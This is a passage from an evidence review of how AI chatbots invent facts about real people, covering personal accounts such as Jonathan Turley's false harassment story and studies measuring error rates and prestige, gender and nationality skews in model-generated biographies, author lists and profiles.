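In 2023 Eugene Volokh, a law professor at UCLA, asked ChatGPT whether sexual harassment by professors had been a problem at American law schools, and requested at least five examples with quotations from newspapers. One example named Jonathan Turley, a law professor at George Washington University. According to ChatGPT, a former student had accused Turley of making suggestive comments and trying to touch her on a class trip to Alaska, and it quoted a Washington Post article from March 2018. Turley (2023) responded in *Defamed by ChatGPT* that nobody had ever accused him of harassment, that he had never taken students on a trip, and that the article did not exist. When the Post looked into the story, Microsoft's Bing repeated the accusation.

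ChatGPT also placed Turley at Georgetown, where he has never taught. Georgetown's law school is more prestigious than the one at George Washington University, where he does teach, so a researcher could count the error as an upgrade, even though it was part of an accusation. But both universities are in Washington and have similar names, so a mix-up seems at least as likely.

Turley suspected that bias in the system or its data was to blame. A simpler explanation is that Volokh asked for at least five cases, and a model that could not produce five real ones could complete the list only by inventing some. Turley later said that three of the five stories were clearly false, according to IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Falsely Accused Me Of Sexually Harassing A Student*. The people who received flattering answers had mostly asked who they were or requested a biography, and biographies tend to be complimentary.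 Whether an invention is flattering or harmful thus depends partly on the question, and a study based only on requests for biographies will probably miss many of the harmful ones. Volokh's test also became difficult to repeat. Users later found that ChatGPT returned an error message when they asked about Turley by name, according to 404 Media's *Not Just David Mayer*.

### Accounts from 2025 and 2026

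By 2025 some chatbots were declining to answer questions about people's private lives, but others still invented spouses. Noor Al-Sibai reported in February 2025, in *If You Ask AI Who You're Married To*, that Google's Gemini had said her husband was Ahmad Durak Sibai. She is unmarried, and the only match she found was a Syrian painter born in 1935 who appears to have died in the 1980s. ChatGPT said one of her colleagues was married to an Austrian composer with the same surname. Both cases suggest the models were working from the name. ChatGPT also told her repeatedly that the writer Rax King was married to "Levon Honkers", a joke from King's social media profile. Anthropic's Claude generally declined to answer.

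One of Al-Sibai's examples is probably a case of mistaken identity. ChatGPT described Joe Wilkins, a Futurism contributor, as a professor who had two children and had published a memoir and several poetry collections. This closely fits an American poet also named Joe Wilkins, though Al-Sibai calls it an elaborate fake biography. A reader who did not know about the poet would have counted the description as another upgrade.

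Kevin Okemwa, in *AI gone wild*, tried to reproduce these results the same week and could not. ChatGPT described him as a technology journalist based in Nairobi and found no indication of his marital status.

The most systematic self-test is still the one by Monperrus, the Stockholm professor, and his list of errors gives some idea of which details recent models make more prestigious. Grok 3, Grok 4 and gpt-oss-20b all wrongly credited him with a grant from the European Research Council, one of the most prestigious in European science, and Grok 4 added an honour from the Association for Computing Machinery. The universities were more ordinary. Models moved his doctorate from Rennes to Lille or Bordeaux, and his postdoctoral work from Darmstadt to places such as Gothenburg, Lille and McGill. A few of the wrong institutions are more prestigious, including EPFL in Switzerland and Paris-Saclay,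 but his list of wrong universities does not include Harvard, Stanford or MIT. The models evidently identified him correctly as a French computer scientist, and most of their guesses would be plausible for someone with that background.

Many other recent accounts concern Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia written by the Grok model and launched by Elon Musk's company xAI in October 2025. Its entries cite web pages, so they are closer to answers with search than to answers from memory. In Prospect's *Elon Musk versus Wikipedia continues an age-old battle over truth* (2025), Zuckerman calls his own entry of nearly 5,000 words "extremely flattering", but the only factual error he reports is in the subtitle of his first book. Much of the flattery may come from Zuckerman himself, because 23 of the entry's 98 citations lead to his personal website. In *Talking to ChatGPT About Yourself* (2025),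 Jon Westfall similarly thought ChatGPT had drawn its admiring profile of him from his own "About Me" page.

In Zuckerman's first account, ChatGPT answered from memory, while in his second, a different company's model had sources to draw on. Comparing them as a before and after therefore can't show whether a 2025 model without those sources would still have given him a Harvard degree.

Other people's entries contained more errors, mostly unrelated to prestige. Tim Bray (2025), a software developer, found significant mistakes in every paragraph of his but does not mention any false honours. The historian Richard Evans told The Guardian (*In Grok we don't trust*, 2025) that his entry named the wrong doctoral supervisor and the wrong predecessor in his Cambridge chair. Charlie Savage, a New York Times reporter, wrote in *Grokipedia's Politicized Hallucinations (About Me)* (2026) that his entry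 had the basic facts right but included damaging inventions, which he blamed on an instruction to Grok to present a conservative viewpoint.

An AI can also repeat an honour invented on a website. In *You Cannot Trust the Robots to Tell the Truth*, the Californian poet D. L. Lang (2025) describes a website that falsely credited her with the grand prize in a 2001 poetry contest in Santa Barbara. When she searched for the contest, Google's AI cited the website and presented its story as fact. It is unclear whether a model wrote the website. According to a second site, she studied English literature at a "prestigious University in Germany". She was born in Germany but studied film at the University of Oklahoma, so the author of that site, human or machine, may have guessed from her birthplace.

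### Women's accounts

Published accounts by women whom a model demoted are hard to find, though one might expect them if models do demote women. Harrison Dupré and Lang were both credited with false achievements, as was the novelist Sue Burke, who describes it in *I do not have secret children* (2026). Grokipedia gave Burke a translation prize, apparently because her name and the prize appeared on the same page of a magazine.

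In *I asked an AI chatbot to tell me about myself*, Katrina Gulliver, a historian who writes mainly about culture, describes a career that Claude invented for her. Claude first told her that it had not heard of her. After she mentioned that she had written for the Wall Street Journal and the Washington Post, it described her as a cybersecurity reporter who had been on staff at The Hill and had published work in Wired and Bloomberg News. Men dominate cybersecurity, so this invention runs against the usual gender stereotype.

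The closest case to a demotion comes from TechCrunch and is retold in All Global News' *No, you can't get your AI to admit to being sexist*. A woman's chatbot kept calling her a "designer" although she had told it her title was "builder". The model was overriding a fact it had been given, which is a different failure from inventing a missing one.

Burke's title refers to another possible stereotype. Her Grokipedia entry stated that she "keeps her family life private" and that biographical accounts mention no children, which she took as a hint that she was hiding some. Her entry alone cannot show whether this has anything to do with her sex, because that depends on how often Grokipedia makes the same remark about men.

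The upgrades these women received don't rule out a stereotype skew. Without a name-swap test, a woman who is given a false MIT degree cannot tell whether a man with her record would have been given both the degree and a professorship.

### The limits of anecdote

One well-documented case proves that a chatbot can invent a Harvard degree, and Zuckerman's repeated attempts show that the error happened more than once. But such cases, however many there are, can't establish how common the error is, because people who get a dull or accurate answer seldom write about it. Okemwa published his failure only because another outlet had just made news with the opposite result.

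Selective publication can distort the apparent direction of a chatbot's errors as well as their frequency. Suppose 1,000 people ask a chatbot about themselves, and it upgrades 100 of them and demotes another 100. If 10% of the upgraded people publish the result but only 2% of the demoted do, readers will see ten upgrades and two demotions, even though the chatbot made both errors equally often. The actual publication rates are unknown. A false Nobel prize makes a better anecdote than a missing master's degree, but collections of complaints probably overrepresent demotions.

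The people who wrote these accounts are also not typical, since nearly all are academics, journalists or authors with a public record for a model to build on and somewhere to publish what they find. Helen Marsh, the drainage engineer, has neither. A model might fill her biography with defaults for engineers, which could be less glamorous than those for writers, or it might reply that it does not know her.

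## Tests in which the truth about the person is known

Tests in which the truth is known avoid the selective publication that distorts personal accounts, because researchers choose the people in advance and count every answer, including unremarkable ones.

No published study appears to have run such a test on the false Harvard degrees and grand job titles that people complained about in 2023. A researcher would have to collect the universities or job titles that models invent for many real people and score each one as more or less prestigious than the true one. Monperrus checked details of this kind, but only for himself. In most known-truth tests, researchers instead name an achievement, such as a paper, a company or a prize, and ask the model who was responsible. The answers can show which people a model names by default, but not which degrees it would give them. For example, a model that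 credited every unfamiliar paper on storm drains to the same famous professor would have a prestige default, but it might never give Helen Marsh a degree from Stanford.

### Obscurity and error

Models make far more mistakes about little-known work than about famous work. To measure the difference, Zhong, Yirga and colleagues (2026), in *Dreaming Up Authors*, drew 9,108 papers from a collection of 1.92 million, spreading them as evenly as they could over eight scientific fields and 13 levels of citation. They gave GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each paper's title and year and asked who wrote it. The models had to reply with a list of names without searching the web, and the instructions gave them no way to abstain.

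Most papers have several authors, so the scoring gives partial credit:

error rate = (wrong names + missed authors) / (correct names + wrong names + missed authors)

Suppose Chen, Patel and Rossi wrote a paper, and a model names its authors as Chen, Kim and Novak. The answer has one correct name, two wrong names and two missing authors, so its error rate is 4/5, or 80%.

For papers with at most two citations, the error rate was above 98% for all three models. For papers with more than 4,096 citations, it was 36% for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 and 17% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The table shows a simpler measure, the share of names in the models' answers that were wrong, averaged over the three models.

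| Citations | Share of the 1.92 million papers | Share of names that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | 36.9% | 98% |
| 17–32 | 12.9% | 94% |
| 129–256 | 2.9% | 86% |
| 1,025–2,048 | 0.1% | 58% |
| More than 4,096 | 0.01% | 24% |

Nearly four in five papers in the collection have 32 citations or fewer, so these models almost always get a typical paper's authors wrong. The effect of citations remained after Zhong and colleagues allowed for field, year, title length and number of authors. Each doubling of a paper's citations cut the odds of an error by about a third, which would lower a 90% error rate to roughly 85%.

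The wrong answers also followed the usual number of authors in each field. The models named an average of 3.1 authors for single-author papers in medicine, where large teams are normal, and 2.1 for those in mathematics.

A model may have learned a fact that it fails to produce. Zhong and colleagues also tested GPT-4o on the same papers with multiple-choice questions, which listed the true author team and three other teams from the same field. Even for papers with at most two citations, it scored 79% after a correction for lucky guesses. GPT-4o may have used clues rather than memory for some answers, since a paper about Brazilian soils probably has Brazilian authors. But it did far better than chance even when a wrong list differed from the true one only by a real collaborator of the first author. A model might therefore pick Bradford for Marsh from a list of four universities, yet write "Stanford"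 when it has to name the university without a list.

Models also carry some information about how obscure a subject is. In two open models, Qwen3-32B and Mistral-Small-3.2-24B, Zhong and colleagues predicted a paper's citation count from the model's internal activity just before the answer began. These predictions explained about 60% of the variation in citations (on a logarithmic scale), while predictions from the title alone explained 13%. In principle, a developer could train a model to use this information to abstain when a subject is obscure.

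The models in *Dreaming Up Authors* had to answer, so their error rates are higher than a chatbot user would see. How much higher depends on the model. In *NameBERT*, Ming, Shi and Hu (2026) asked several models 1,041 factual questions, each with a person's name as the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet declined about 60% of them. GPT-4o declined far less often, so they based their analysis of wrong answers on it. It answered 33.6% of the questions correctly.

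Biography tests come closer to Marsh's case, because they start with a person. The one OpenAI used for GPT-5 comes from *FActScore* (2023), which sampled 183 people with Wikipedia pages from five levels of fame and four regions of the world. People in the least famous group have fewer than 100 mentions or page views. This sampling makes it possible to compare accuracy for famous and obscure people, or for Europeans and Asians. But the score gives every false claim the same weight, so a false Harvard degree counts as much as a false criminal conviction.

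The score can also miss errors that arise when a model combines facts about different people with the same name. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024) attributes this to checking each claim separately. If a model blends Dick Hanley the swimmer with Dick Hanley the American football coach, every sentence may be true of one of them even though the biography as a whole is false.

How obscure a person is to a model also depends partly on the language of the question. *Multi-FAct* (2024) compared GPT-4's accuracy across regions in several languages. In Chinese, GPT-4 produced more correct facts about Eastern Asia than about any other region, while in English it did best on North America and was fairly even across the rest.

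Fan and Gardent (2022), in *Generating Full Length Wikipedia Biographies*, measured how well search works for people with little written about them online. They built a system that searched for a person, picked out relevant sentences and wrote an encyclopedia article from them. They tested it on 1,527 women who already had Wikipedia articles and on a general set of biographies. The pages the system found contained 25% of the words in the women's real articles, compared with 40% for the general set.

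The generated articles about women were also less like the real ones. On ROUGE-L, a score from 0 to 100 based on the longest sequence of words two texts share in the same order, the system got 21.8 for people in general, 19.3 for women, 18.4 for women in Asia and 17.3 for women in Africa. ROUGE-L measures similarity of wording, so inventing an Oxford degree might lower the score no more than leaving out a real one. Fan and Gardent had no matching set of men, so the gap may reflect how much had been written about these particular women rather than their sex.

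Their system used BART, a model from 2019, and its articles were poor by current standards. People checked 100 generated sections and found that 68% of the information was not in the real article. They could confirm only 17% of these additions from the web pages. GPT-5 makes far fewer errors in biographies, but OpenAI published only overall rates, which do not show whether women in Africa still get worse biographies than other people.

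### The nationality of invented names

*Dreaming Up Authors* and *NameBERT* both tested whether models' errors skew in a particular direction, such as replacing a Japanese scientist's name with an English one. Both found little sign of this in the overall totals.

Zhong and colleagues used the program EthnicSeer to sort surnames into 12 groups, such as Chinese, Indian, Russian and English/Western. They compared the wrong names with the names in their full collection of papers in two ways. One was to count a surname once for every paper on which a model wrongly gave it, which reflects what users would see. By this count, the mix of groups was almost the same among the wrong names as in the collection. Chinese surnames, for example, made up 16.2% of the names in the collection and 17.3% of the wrong names. Cramér's V, a measure of difference that runs from 0 (identical) to 1, was between 0.031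 and 0.035 for the three models.

The other count included each distinct surname only once, which shows how varied the invented names were. The differences were larger in this count but still small, with a Cramér's V of 0.09 to 0.10. The table shows each group's share of the distinct wrong surnames divided by its share of the distinct surnames in the collection, so 1 would mean no skew.

| Group | Ratio, lowest to highest of the three models |
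|---|---|
| English/Western | 1.5–1.6 |
| Korean | 1.4–1.8 |
| Japanese | 1.4–1.6 |
| French | 0.73–0.75 |
| Russian | 0.60–0.67 |

GPT-4o's wrong answers included 4.3% of the English/Western surnames in the collection (4,762 of 110,279) but only 1.6% of the Russian ones (1,028 of 64,251). If Russian surnames still made up about the right share of its wrong answers, it must have repeated a small set of them, much as a model might repeatedly name Stanford when it invents someone's university. The study did not test for prestige, because it did not check whether these surnames belonged to eminent Russian scientists.

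Ming and colleagues found much the same on their 1,041 questions. The mix of nationalities among GPT-4o's wrong names largely matched the mix among the right ones. Its accuracy varied considerably between groups, which they concluded was the greater concern. Yifan Hu is an author of both studies, so they are not fully independent.

Matching totals can hide errors that cancel out. If a model gave Chinese names to 100 papers by Japanese authors, and Japanese names to 100 papers by Chinese authors, the totals would still match. To rule this out, a researcher would have to compare each wrong name with the true one it replaced. The baseline in *Dreaming Up Authors* also does not match the sample the models were asked about. It covers all 1.92 million papers, while highly cited papers were far more common in the sample. EthnicSeer also makes many mistakes. When Ming and colleagues tried it on academics'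 names, it agreed with the country where the person worked only 68% of the time. Such mistakes mix the groups together, which would make a real skew look smaller.

### Founders, film stars and Nobel laureates

Rhue, Goethals and Sundararajan (2024), in *Evaluating LLMs for Gender Disparities in Notable Persons*, tested whether models answer differently about women and men. They asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 who founded each company on a Forbes list of start-ups, who won each Nobel prize since 1901, and who won the Oscars for best actor and best actress. They asked each question five times at each of three temperatures and counted an answer as right if the surname matched. The table shows how often the models gave a wrong name or declined to answer at temperature 0.

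| | GPT-3.5, women | GPT-3.5, men | GPT-4, women | GPT-4, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founders | 94.0% | 95.0% | 60.9% | 65.8% |
| Oscar winners | 37.5% | 29.2% | 3.1% | 2.3% |
| Nobel laureates | 24.1% | 35.2% | 2.0% | 4.3% |

GPT-3.5 was worse at recalling actresses than actors, but better at recalling female Nobel prize winners than male ones. Fame explains this reversal better than sex does, which fits the link between obscurity and error. Google returned 17% fewer results for the women who had won Oscars than for the men, but 260% more for the women who had won Nobel prizes. A study of only one profession could easily have reached the wrong conclusion about gender.

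GPT-3.5 always gave a name when asked who founded a company, while GPT-4 often declined. GPT-4 declined more often when the founder was a man and gave a wrong name more often when the founder was a woman, even though it recalled the female founders slightly better overall.

The founders the models named leaned towards men in every industry. In law and policy, women had founded more than half of the companies on the list, but they made up only about 20% of the founders either model named. Answers that listed more founders had a smaller share of women. These results are the best evidence from a known-truth test that invented answers about real achievements follow a gender stereotype. But the answer key had only one founder per company, so the test might have counted a real co-founder as an invention. Also, if Forbes chose a larger share of women than there are among founders generally, a model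 with accurate base rates would also name too few women for this list.

The Nobel prizes gave the opposite result. Men made up 85% of GPT-4's wrong names but are about 95% of laureates, so it named women too often. In physics, a single name, Marie Curie, accounted for the excess. GPT-4 may have fallen back on one of the most famous scientists in history, but counting only women and men would make it look as if the model overcorrects for sexism.

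These results are now mainly of historical interest. GPT-4 already avoided most of the errors about prize winners. In GPT-4's answers about founders, Rhue and colleagues also found a weaker link between how feminine an industry's name sounds and how many women the model named. Nobody appears to have repeated the test on models from 2025 or 2026. Those models would probably recall nearly all the laureates, so a useful repeat would need to ask about people as obscure as the founders were in 2023.

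### Credit for papers that do not exist

The closest thing to a large test of prestige skew uses errors in published papers. Researchers who use a chatbot to find references sometimes cite papers that do not exist, and the false reference may name a real scholar as the author. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, searched Semantic Scholar, OpenAlex and Google Scholar for 111 million references from 2.5 million papers. Typing errors and gaps in the databases had always made some references impossible to find, but the share that could not be found was steady until late 2022 and then rose sharply. Zhao and colleagues attribute the rise to language models and estimate that it amounted to 146,932 invented references in 2025 in the four collections they studied.

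The researchers then looked at who received the credit, using the references in papers on arXiv, where scientists post papers before publication. The names in invented references were 22% less likely than usual to match any known scholar, so many of the names were probably invented too. The real people whose names did match had published 69% more papers and had 58% more citations than scholars credited in real references from the same month and field. Real references already favour well-known scholars, and invented references that name real people favour them even more.

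The invented references also had a higher share of male names, a difference Zhao and colleagues call suggestive. The share was 6.4 percentage points higher, a relative increase of 7.6%, which implies a rise from about 84% to about 91%.

This study measures the direction of errors about real people in the output of whatever models thousands of scientists were using, but it includes only the errors those scientists failed to remove. Authors may check a reference to an unknown scholar more carefully than one with a familiar name, in which case the bias towards famous scholars would come partly from their checking. A common name is also easier to match to a prolific scholar by accident, although Zhao and colleagues reduced this risk by accepting a match only if the citing paper was close to the scholar's subject.

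They found a similar lean in the real references of papers that also contained invented ones, which suggests that chatbots favour prominent scholars even when they recommend real work. Inexperience could also explain the pattern, because authors whose papers contained invented references had published much less than their peers, and newcomers to a field may cite its best-known names with or without a chatbot.

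Tests that ask models to recommend experts mostly give similar results. In *Whose Name Comes Up?*, Barolo, Valentin and colleagues (2025) asked six open models to name physicists and compared the answers with records from the American Physical Society and OpenAlex. The models usually named real scientists, though less reliably when the question specified a subfield, a period or a level of seniority. They favoured senior and highly cited scholars, named too many White scientists and too few Asian ones, and reproduced the field's existing majority of men.

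In a later study with the same main title, *Whose Name Comes Up?*, Sánchez-Guzmán, Eberhard and colleagues (2026) varied the language, location and role in prompts to 43 models. Prompts that mentioned South Africa produced less accurate lists. Prompts that mentioned Japan produced accurate but uniform lists, dominated by very productive scholars.

*Who Gets Recommended?* (2025) found no such skew when it asked three models to recommend papers rather than people. The authors' gender, race and country did not differ significantly from the real distribution, and the models did not favour highly cited papers. The different task may explain the disagreement, since asking for experts encourages models to name eminent people, while asking for papers on a topic does not. This also makes a recommendation weaker evidence than an invented reference, because naming a famous physicist when asked for an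 expert is not an error, even if models do it too often.

All of this evidence concerns which person a model credits with an achievement. If the same habit affected Marsh, the model would most likely credit her conference talks to somebody better known, which would make her record look thinner. Testing whether a model would also embellish the record of someone it has barely heard of requires obscure people whose true records are available, and one way to get those records is to ask the people themselves. Staufer and Morehouse (2026), in *What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?*, built a tool that does this and tried it with residents of the European Union and eight models, including GPT-4o. Participants supply facts about themselves, and the tool measures how strongly a model links those facts to their names. It was designed to check privacy, but the same answers could show whether the model's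 wrong guesses about a person's education or work are more impressive than the truth.

### Guesses about people who defy a stereotype

A model that guesses from stereotypes will often be right about people who fit them, so a test needs to include people who do not. *The Personalization Mirage* (Sun, Zhang and Sheng, 2026) uses profiles of 150 imaginary users, each with 15 fixed attributes. A third of the users fit common stereotypes of their occupation or background, a third defy them and a third are neutral. Derek Park, one of the users who defy them, is a kindergarten teacher who knits, lifts weights competitively and listens to death metal.

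Twelve models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, received only three facts about each user and carried out six tasks, such as describing the user's home, choosing a birthday present or writing a dating profile. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, split the answers into 143,616 claims and marked whether the three facts supported each one. In a sample of 400 claims, it agreed with a human checker 95% of the time on whether a claim went beyond the evidence.

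On average, 41.6% of a model's claims had too little support. The share ranged from 35.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 48.7% for the small Qwen3-8B. About a quarter of these claims relied on a stereotype, such as the idea that a software engineer must live in a modern, functional apartment, and the rest had no apparent basis.

| Users | Claims based on a stereotype | Other unsupported claims | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
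| Fit the stereotype | 12.7% | 32.1% | 44.8% |
| Neutral | 12.0% | 31.8% | 43.9% |
| Defy the stereotype | 7.6% | 29.4% | 37.0% |

All 12 models made fewer unsupported claims about the users who defied a stereotype. The models were given only the three facts, not the full profiles, and for Derek Park these included a hand-knitted scarf and a 500-pound deadlift. Such facts are evidence that the usual picture of a kindergarten teacher does not fit. A real teacher who mentioned only the classroom would provide no such evidence, however unusual the rest of his life was, so the result does not show that models adapt to unusual people in general.

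The percentages count claims that the three facts don't support, even if the full profile shows them to be true. They therefore don't show how often stereotyped guesses were wrong about the people who defied them. The judging model also had the full profile and separately marked whether each claim was correct. Comparing those marks across the three groups would test directly whether guesses follow stereotypes when the truth does not. Even that comparison would provide little evidence about gender or nationality, since most of the revealed facts concern work and hobbies, and none about prestige, which Sun and colleagues did not score. The users are also imaginary, and a language model wrote 72 of the 150 profiles, so some of the unusual people are unusual in ways that a model would think of.

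The models made far fewer errors when reasoning about the user than when writing something for them. When asked to list what they could reasonably infer from the same three facts, they made incorrect inferences only 0.7% to 4.6% of the time. A request for a biography is more like the dating profile task than the list of inferences, because it calls for a finished text and does not require the model to separate the facts it was given from its guesses.

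## Elite universities and careers in generated professional profiles

Known-truth tests provide little evidence about degrees and job titles. Proxy studies provide more, because researchers can ask a model to invent a person with a particular job or employer and record the education and career it gives them. The results depend heavily on how well the real people used for comparison match the invented ones.

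### Tech workers from four universities

Ranjan and Gupta (2024), in *Evaluation of LLMs Biases Towards Elite Universities*, asked ChatGPT 3.5, Gemini and Claude 3 Sonnet to invent employees of Google, Meta and Microsoft. They collected 144 profiles from each model, 432 in all, across six jobs ranging from software engineer to vice-president. They typically requested a brief persona for, say, a software engineer at Microsoft, including university and gender. For comparison, they looked up how many LinkedIn members with each job at those companies had attended Stanford, MIT, Harvard or the University of California, Berkeley. They report that the four universities appeared 72.45% of the time in the models' profiles and 8.56% of the time on LinkedIn.

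The 72.45% figure is the number of mentions divided by the number of profiles (313 mentions in 432 profiles), not the share of people. An engineer with a bachelor's degree from Berkeley and a master's from Stanford counts twice, so the figure can exceed 100%. ChatGPT's was 116.67%, with 168 mentions in 144 profiles.

The LinkedIn total of 8.56% is too low for a fair comparison because the two groups differ in seniority. The generated profiles are split equally among vice-presidents, directors and entry-level staff. Real companies employ far more engineers than vice-presidents, so the LinkedIn total mostly reflects junior staff, who are less likely to have attended one of the four universities.

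| Mentions per 100 people | LinkedIn | ChatGPT 3.5 | Claude 3 Sonnet | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entry level | 7.0 | 108.3 | 70.8 | 18.8 |
| Directors | 16.6 | 112.5 | 54.2 | 33.3 |
| Vice-presidents | 22.9 | 129.2 | 93.8 | 31.3 |
| All, as published | 8.6 | 116.7 | 72.9 | 27.8 |
| All, with the levels weighted equally | 15.5 | 116.7 | 72.9 | 27.8 |

Weighting the three levels equally nearly doubles the benchmark, to 15.5%. The ratio of each model's rate to the benchmark then falls from 3.2 to 1.8 for Gemini, from 8.5 to 4.7 for Claude, and from 13.6 to 7.5 for ChatGPT.

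ChatGPT's profiles still show a prestige skew after both corrections, and Claude's probably do too. If no profile lists more than three degrees, ChatGPT's 168 mentions must come from at least 56 profiles (39%) and Claude's 105 mentions from at least 35 (24%). Both shares exceed 15.5%. Gemini's 40 mentions could come from as few as 14 profiles (10%), so these totals do not establish that it had a skew.

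Claude's margin is less secure than ChatGPT's because the LinkedIn figures are probably still too low. Ranjan and Gupta divided by all members with a given job, including any who listed no university. They also don't mention filtering by country, so the benchmark may include engineers in Hyderabad and Dublin, while a model asked in English about Microsoft may well generate a profile of someone in the United States. The LinkedIn shares for the four universities add up to 6.30% rather than 8.56%, which casts further doubt on the data.

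On LinkedIn, the four universities were more than three times as common among vice-presidents as among entry-level staff, but in ChatGPT's profiles they were only about a fifth more common. ChatGPT therefore mentioned them at 16 times the LinkedIn rate for entry-level staff, compared with under 6 times for vice-presidents. A model might produce this pattern if it had learned about Google's staff from published biographies, which mostly describe senior people, and applied the same picture to everyone. This cannot be the whole explanation, because even the vice-presidents on LinkedIn had only 23 mentions per 100 people. Either executives with published biographies are much more likely than other executives to have attended these universities, or the model also exaggerated the most common answers, which a low temperature or post-training could cause.

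No published study appears to have repeated this count with a model from 2026. The original figures are still cited, sometimes inaccurately. *Institutional Prestige as Geographic Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites them as showing that top-ranked institutions account for 8.56% of "real enrolment", but the figure describes staff at three technology companies.

For real people, the finding is most relevant to someone with a famous employer and no public record of their education, such as a little-known engineer at Google. If a model had information only about the employer, it might well add a Stanford degree. The finding is weaker evidence about Helen Marsh, because a county council does not suggest Stanford the way Google does.

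### Academic careers that match the employer

A modest employer may even lead a model to invent a less distinguished career. Howell, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this with academics in *Prestige over merit*. They combined 40 imaginary names with ten fields and four real universities, and had OpenAI's GPT-4.1-nano write five CVs for each combination, for a total of 8,000. The high-prestige employers were Harvard and Stanford, and the low-prestige ones were nearby public universities in the same states, Bridgewater State in Massachusetts and California State University, Stanislaus.

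Besides the person's name, field and university, the prompt included their gender and race, the university's level of prestige, and an instruction to keep the details consistent. The experiment therefore shows what kind of career the model matches to each employer, which may be more stereotyped than what it would write without those labels.

| Average per CV | Harvard or Stanford | Bridgewater State or Stanislaus |
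|---|---|---|
| Publications | 39 | 15 |
| Citations per paper in its first year | 15.0 | 6.3 |
| Impact factor of the journals (a measure of how often other papers cite them) | 4.2 | 2.7 |

After adjusting for field, gender and race, Howell and colleagues found that the generated academics at the low-prestige universities had 63% fewer publications and 74% fewer total citations. Some difference is realistic, because Harvard and Stanford hire and promote people largely for their research, while Bridgewater State and Stanislaus do much less research. The study has no publication records for real staff at the four universities, so it cannot show how much the model exaggerated the gap.

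The result for tenure, a permanent academic post, is more clearly wrong. The odds of having tenure, meaning the number of people with it divided by the number without it, were about 26 times higher in the Harvard and Stanford CVs. Roughly half of those academics had tenure, compared with a few per cent of the others. In national statistics, tenure is more common at less research-intensive institutions, so Howell and colleagues call the model's gradient inverted. Exaggerating a real difference would not reverse its direction, so this error suggests that the model adds tenure as another sign of success for people who already have a prestigious employer. However, the national figures compare broad types of institution, and the true rates at these four universities could differ.

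Almost all the imaginary academics had a doctorate from a high-prestige university, including at least 98% of those working at Bridgewater State or Stanislaus. This is weaker evidence of prestige skew than it looks, because Howell and colleagues counted every American university in the top Carnegie category for research as high-prestige, along with foreign universities in a global top 100. That Carnegie category includes Harvard but also large public universities, where many real lecturers at teaching-focused universities earned their doctorates. The narrow range of answers is stronger evidence, since the 8,000 CVs named only 71 universities, most often Harvard, Berkeley and Stanford.

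Howell and colleagues report that 31.1% of the women and 54.6% of the men in the CVs had tenure, compared with 40.8% and 53.7% of full-time teaching staff nationally. They conclude that the model exaggerated a real gap. But their tenure figures are inconsistent with the rest of their results. Half the CVs were for women, so the figures imply an overall tenure rate of 43%. Their appendix implies a rate of about 26%, because tenured academics averaged 64 publications, untenured ones 14 and everyone together 27.

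In the generated CVs, women have 43% lower odds of tenure than men after controlling for field, race and employer prestige. The national percentages imply 41% lower odds. The CVs therefore disadvantage women, as real academic careers do, but it is uncertain whether the model widened the gap.

The gender gap in research was smaller, with women averaging 24.5 publications and men 29.6. When the model wrote out individual publications, the average impact factor of the journals was almost the same for women (5.40) and men (5.43). White academics averaged 34 publications, Black and Hispanic academics 27, and Asian academics 24. The low figure for Asian academics contradicts the common stereotype that they are unusually high achievers, so these gaps do not simply follow group stereotypes.

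Howell and colleagues also tested whether an employer's prestige changes how a model judges someone's work. They took ten recent papers from the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, removed the authors' names and presented each paper to GPT-4o-mini as the work of an imaginary author at one of the same four universities. The model scored identical papers lower when the author worked at a low-prestige university, by 1.0% when acting as an editor and 0.6% when acting as a reviewer. As a reviewer, it also recommended rejection half a percentage point more often, though that result was only just statistically significant. Women fared worse relative to men at low-prestige universities than at Harvard or Stanford. These effects are much smaller than the gaps in the CVs. One reason may be that the reviewer had a whole paper to judge, while the CV writer had only a few labels. The two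 experiments also used different models.

The CVs and the profiles of tech workers suggest that an employer can make an invented career more or less prestigious than real ones. Ranjan and Gupta's models made Google's engineers more elite than real ones. Howell and colleagues' model gave most academics at Bridgewater State and Stanislaus no tenure, although many real academics at such places have it. A model given only the fact that Marsh worked for a county council might understate her career in the same way.

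### Profiles without an employer

In *The Personality Trap*, Amidei, Ferreira and colleagues (2026) gave five models prompts that each contained one set of answers to a 24-question personality test, but no name or job. The models had to imagine the person who gave the answers and provide their age, gender, race, occupation and location, among other things. Earlier researchers had generated the 826 sets of answers by having GPT-4o play a group of students, mostly women, with an average age of about 19.

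| Share of imagined people | White | Black | Female |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 88.6% | 1.0% | 90.8% |
| GPT-4o | 99.0% | 0.1% | 25.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 62.0% | 0% | 87.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 99.1% | 0% | 22.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The models had similar defaults for race but not for gender. Claude was the main exception on race, making 35% of the people it invented Asian. The imagined people were about 30 on average, and typically lived in large American cities or London and worked in finance, technology, design, research or health.

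Amidei and colleagues describe these populations as WEIRD, a psychology acronym for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic. The models did not have to state anyone's education, so "educated" is an inference from the jobs. Those jobs suggest that the models seldom generated cleaners or lorry drivers, which would be a mild prestige skew compared with the general population. The jobs do not show whether the models would have named Harvard over a less famous university.

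In the same experiment, Amidei and colleagues found a strong stereotype skew when they altered the answers to give the highest possible score for psychoticism, a trait associated with aggression and antisocial behaviour. The share of non-binary people rose from 29% to 89% in GPT-4o and from 3% to 97% in Claude, but barely changed in the Llama models. Amidei and colleagues know of no research linking the trait to gender identity.

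Wang, Brignac and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models*, gave four models either a name or a description such as "Hispanic male" and asked for a profile that included social class and occupation. One model, GPT-4o-mini, showed the opposite of a prestige skew. It produced no upper-class people from 1,000 prompts with male and female names, whereas the paper's effect sizes imply that about one American in six is upper class in the reference data. The model's most common occupations were graphic designer, teacher and social worker, which usually require some education but are not elite.

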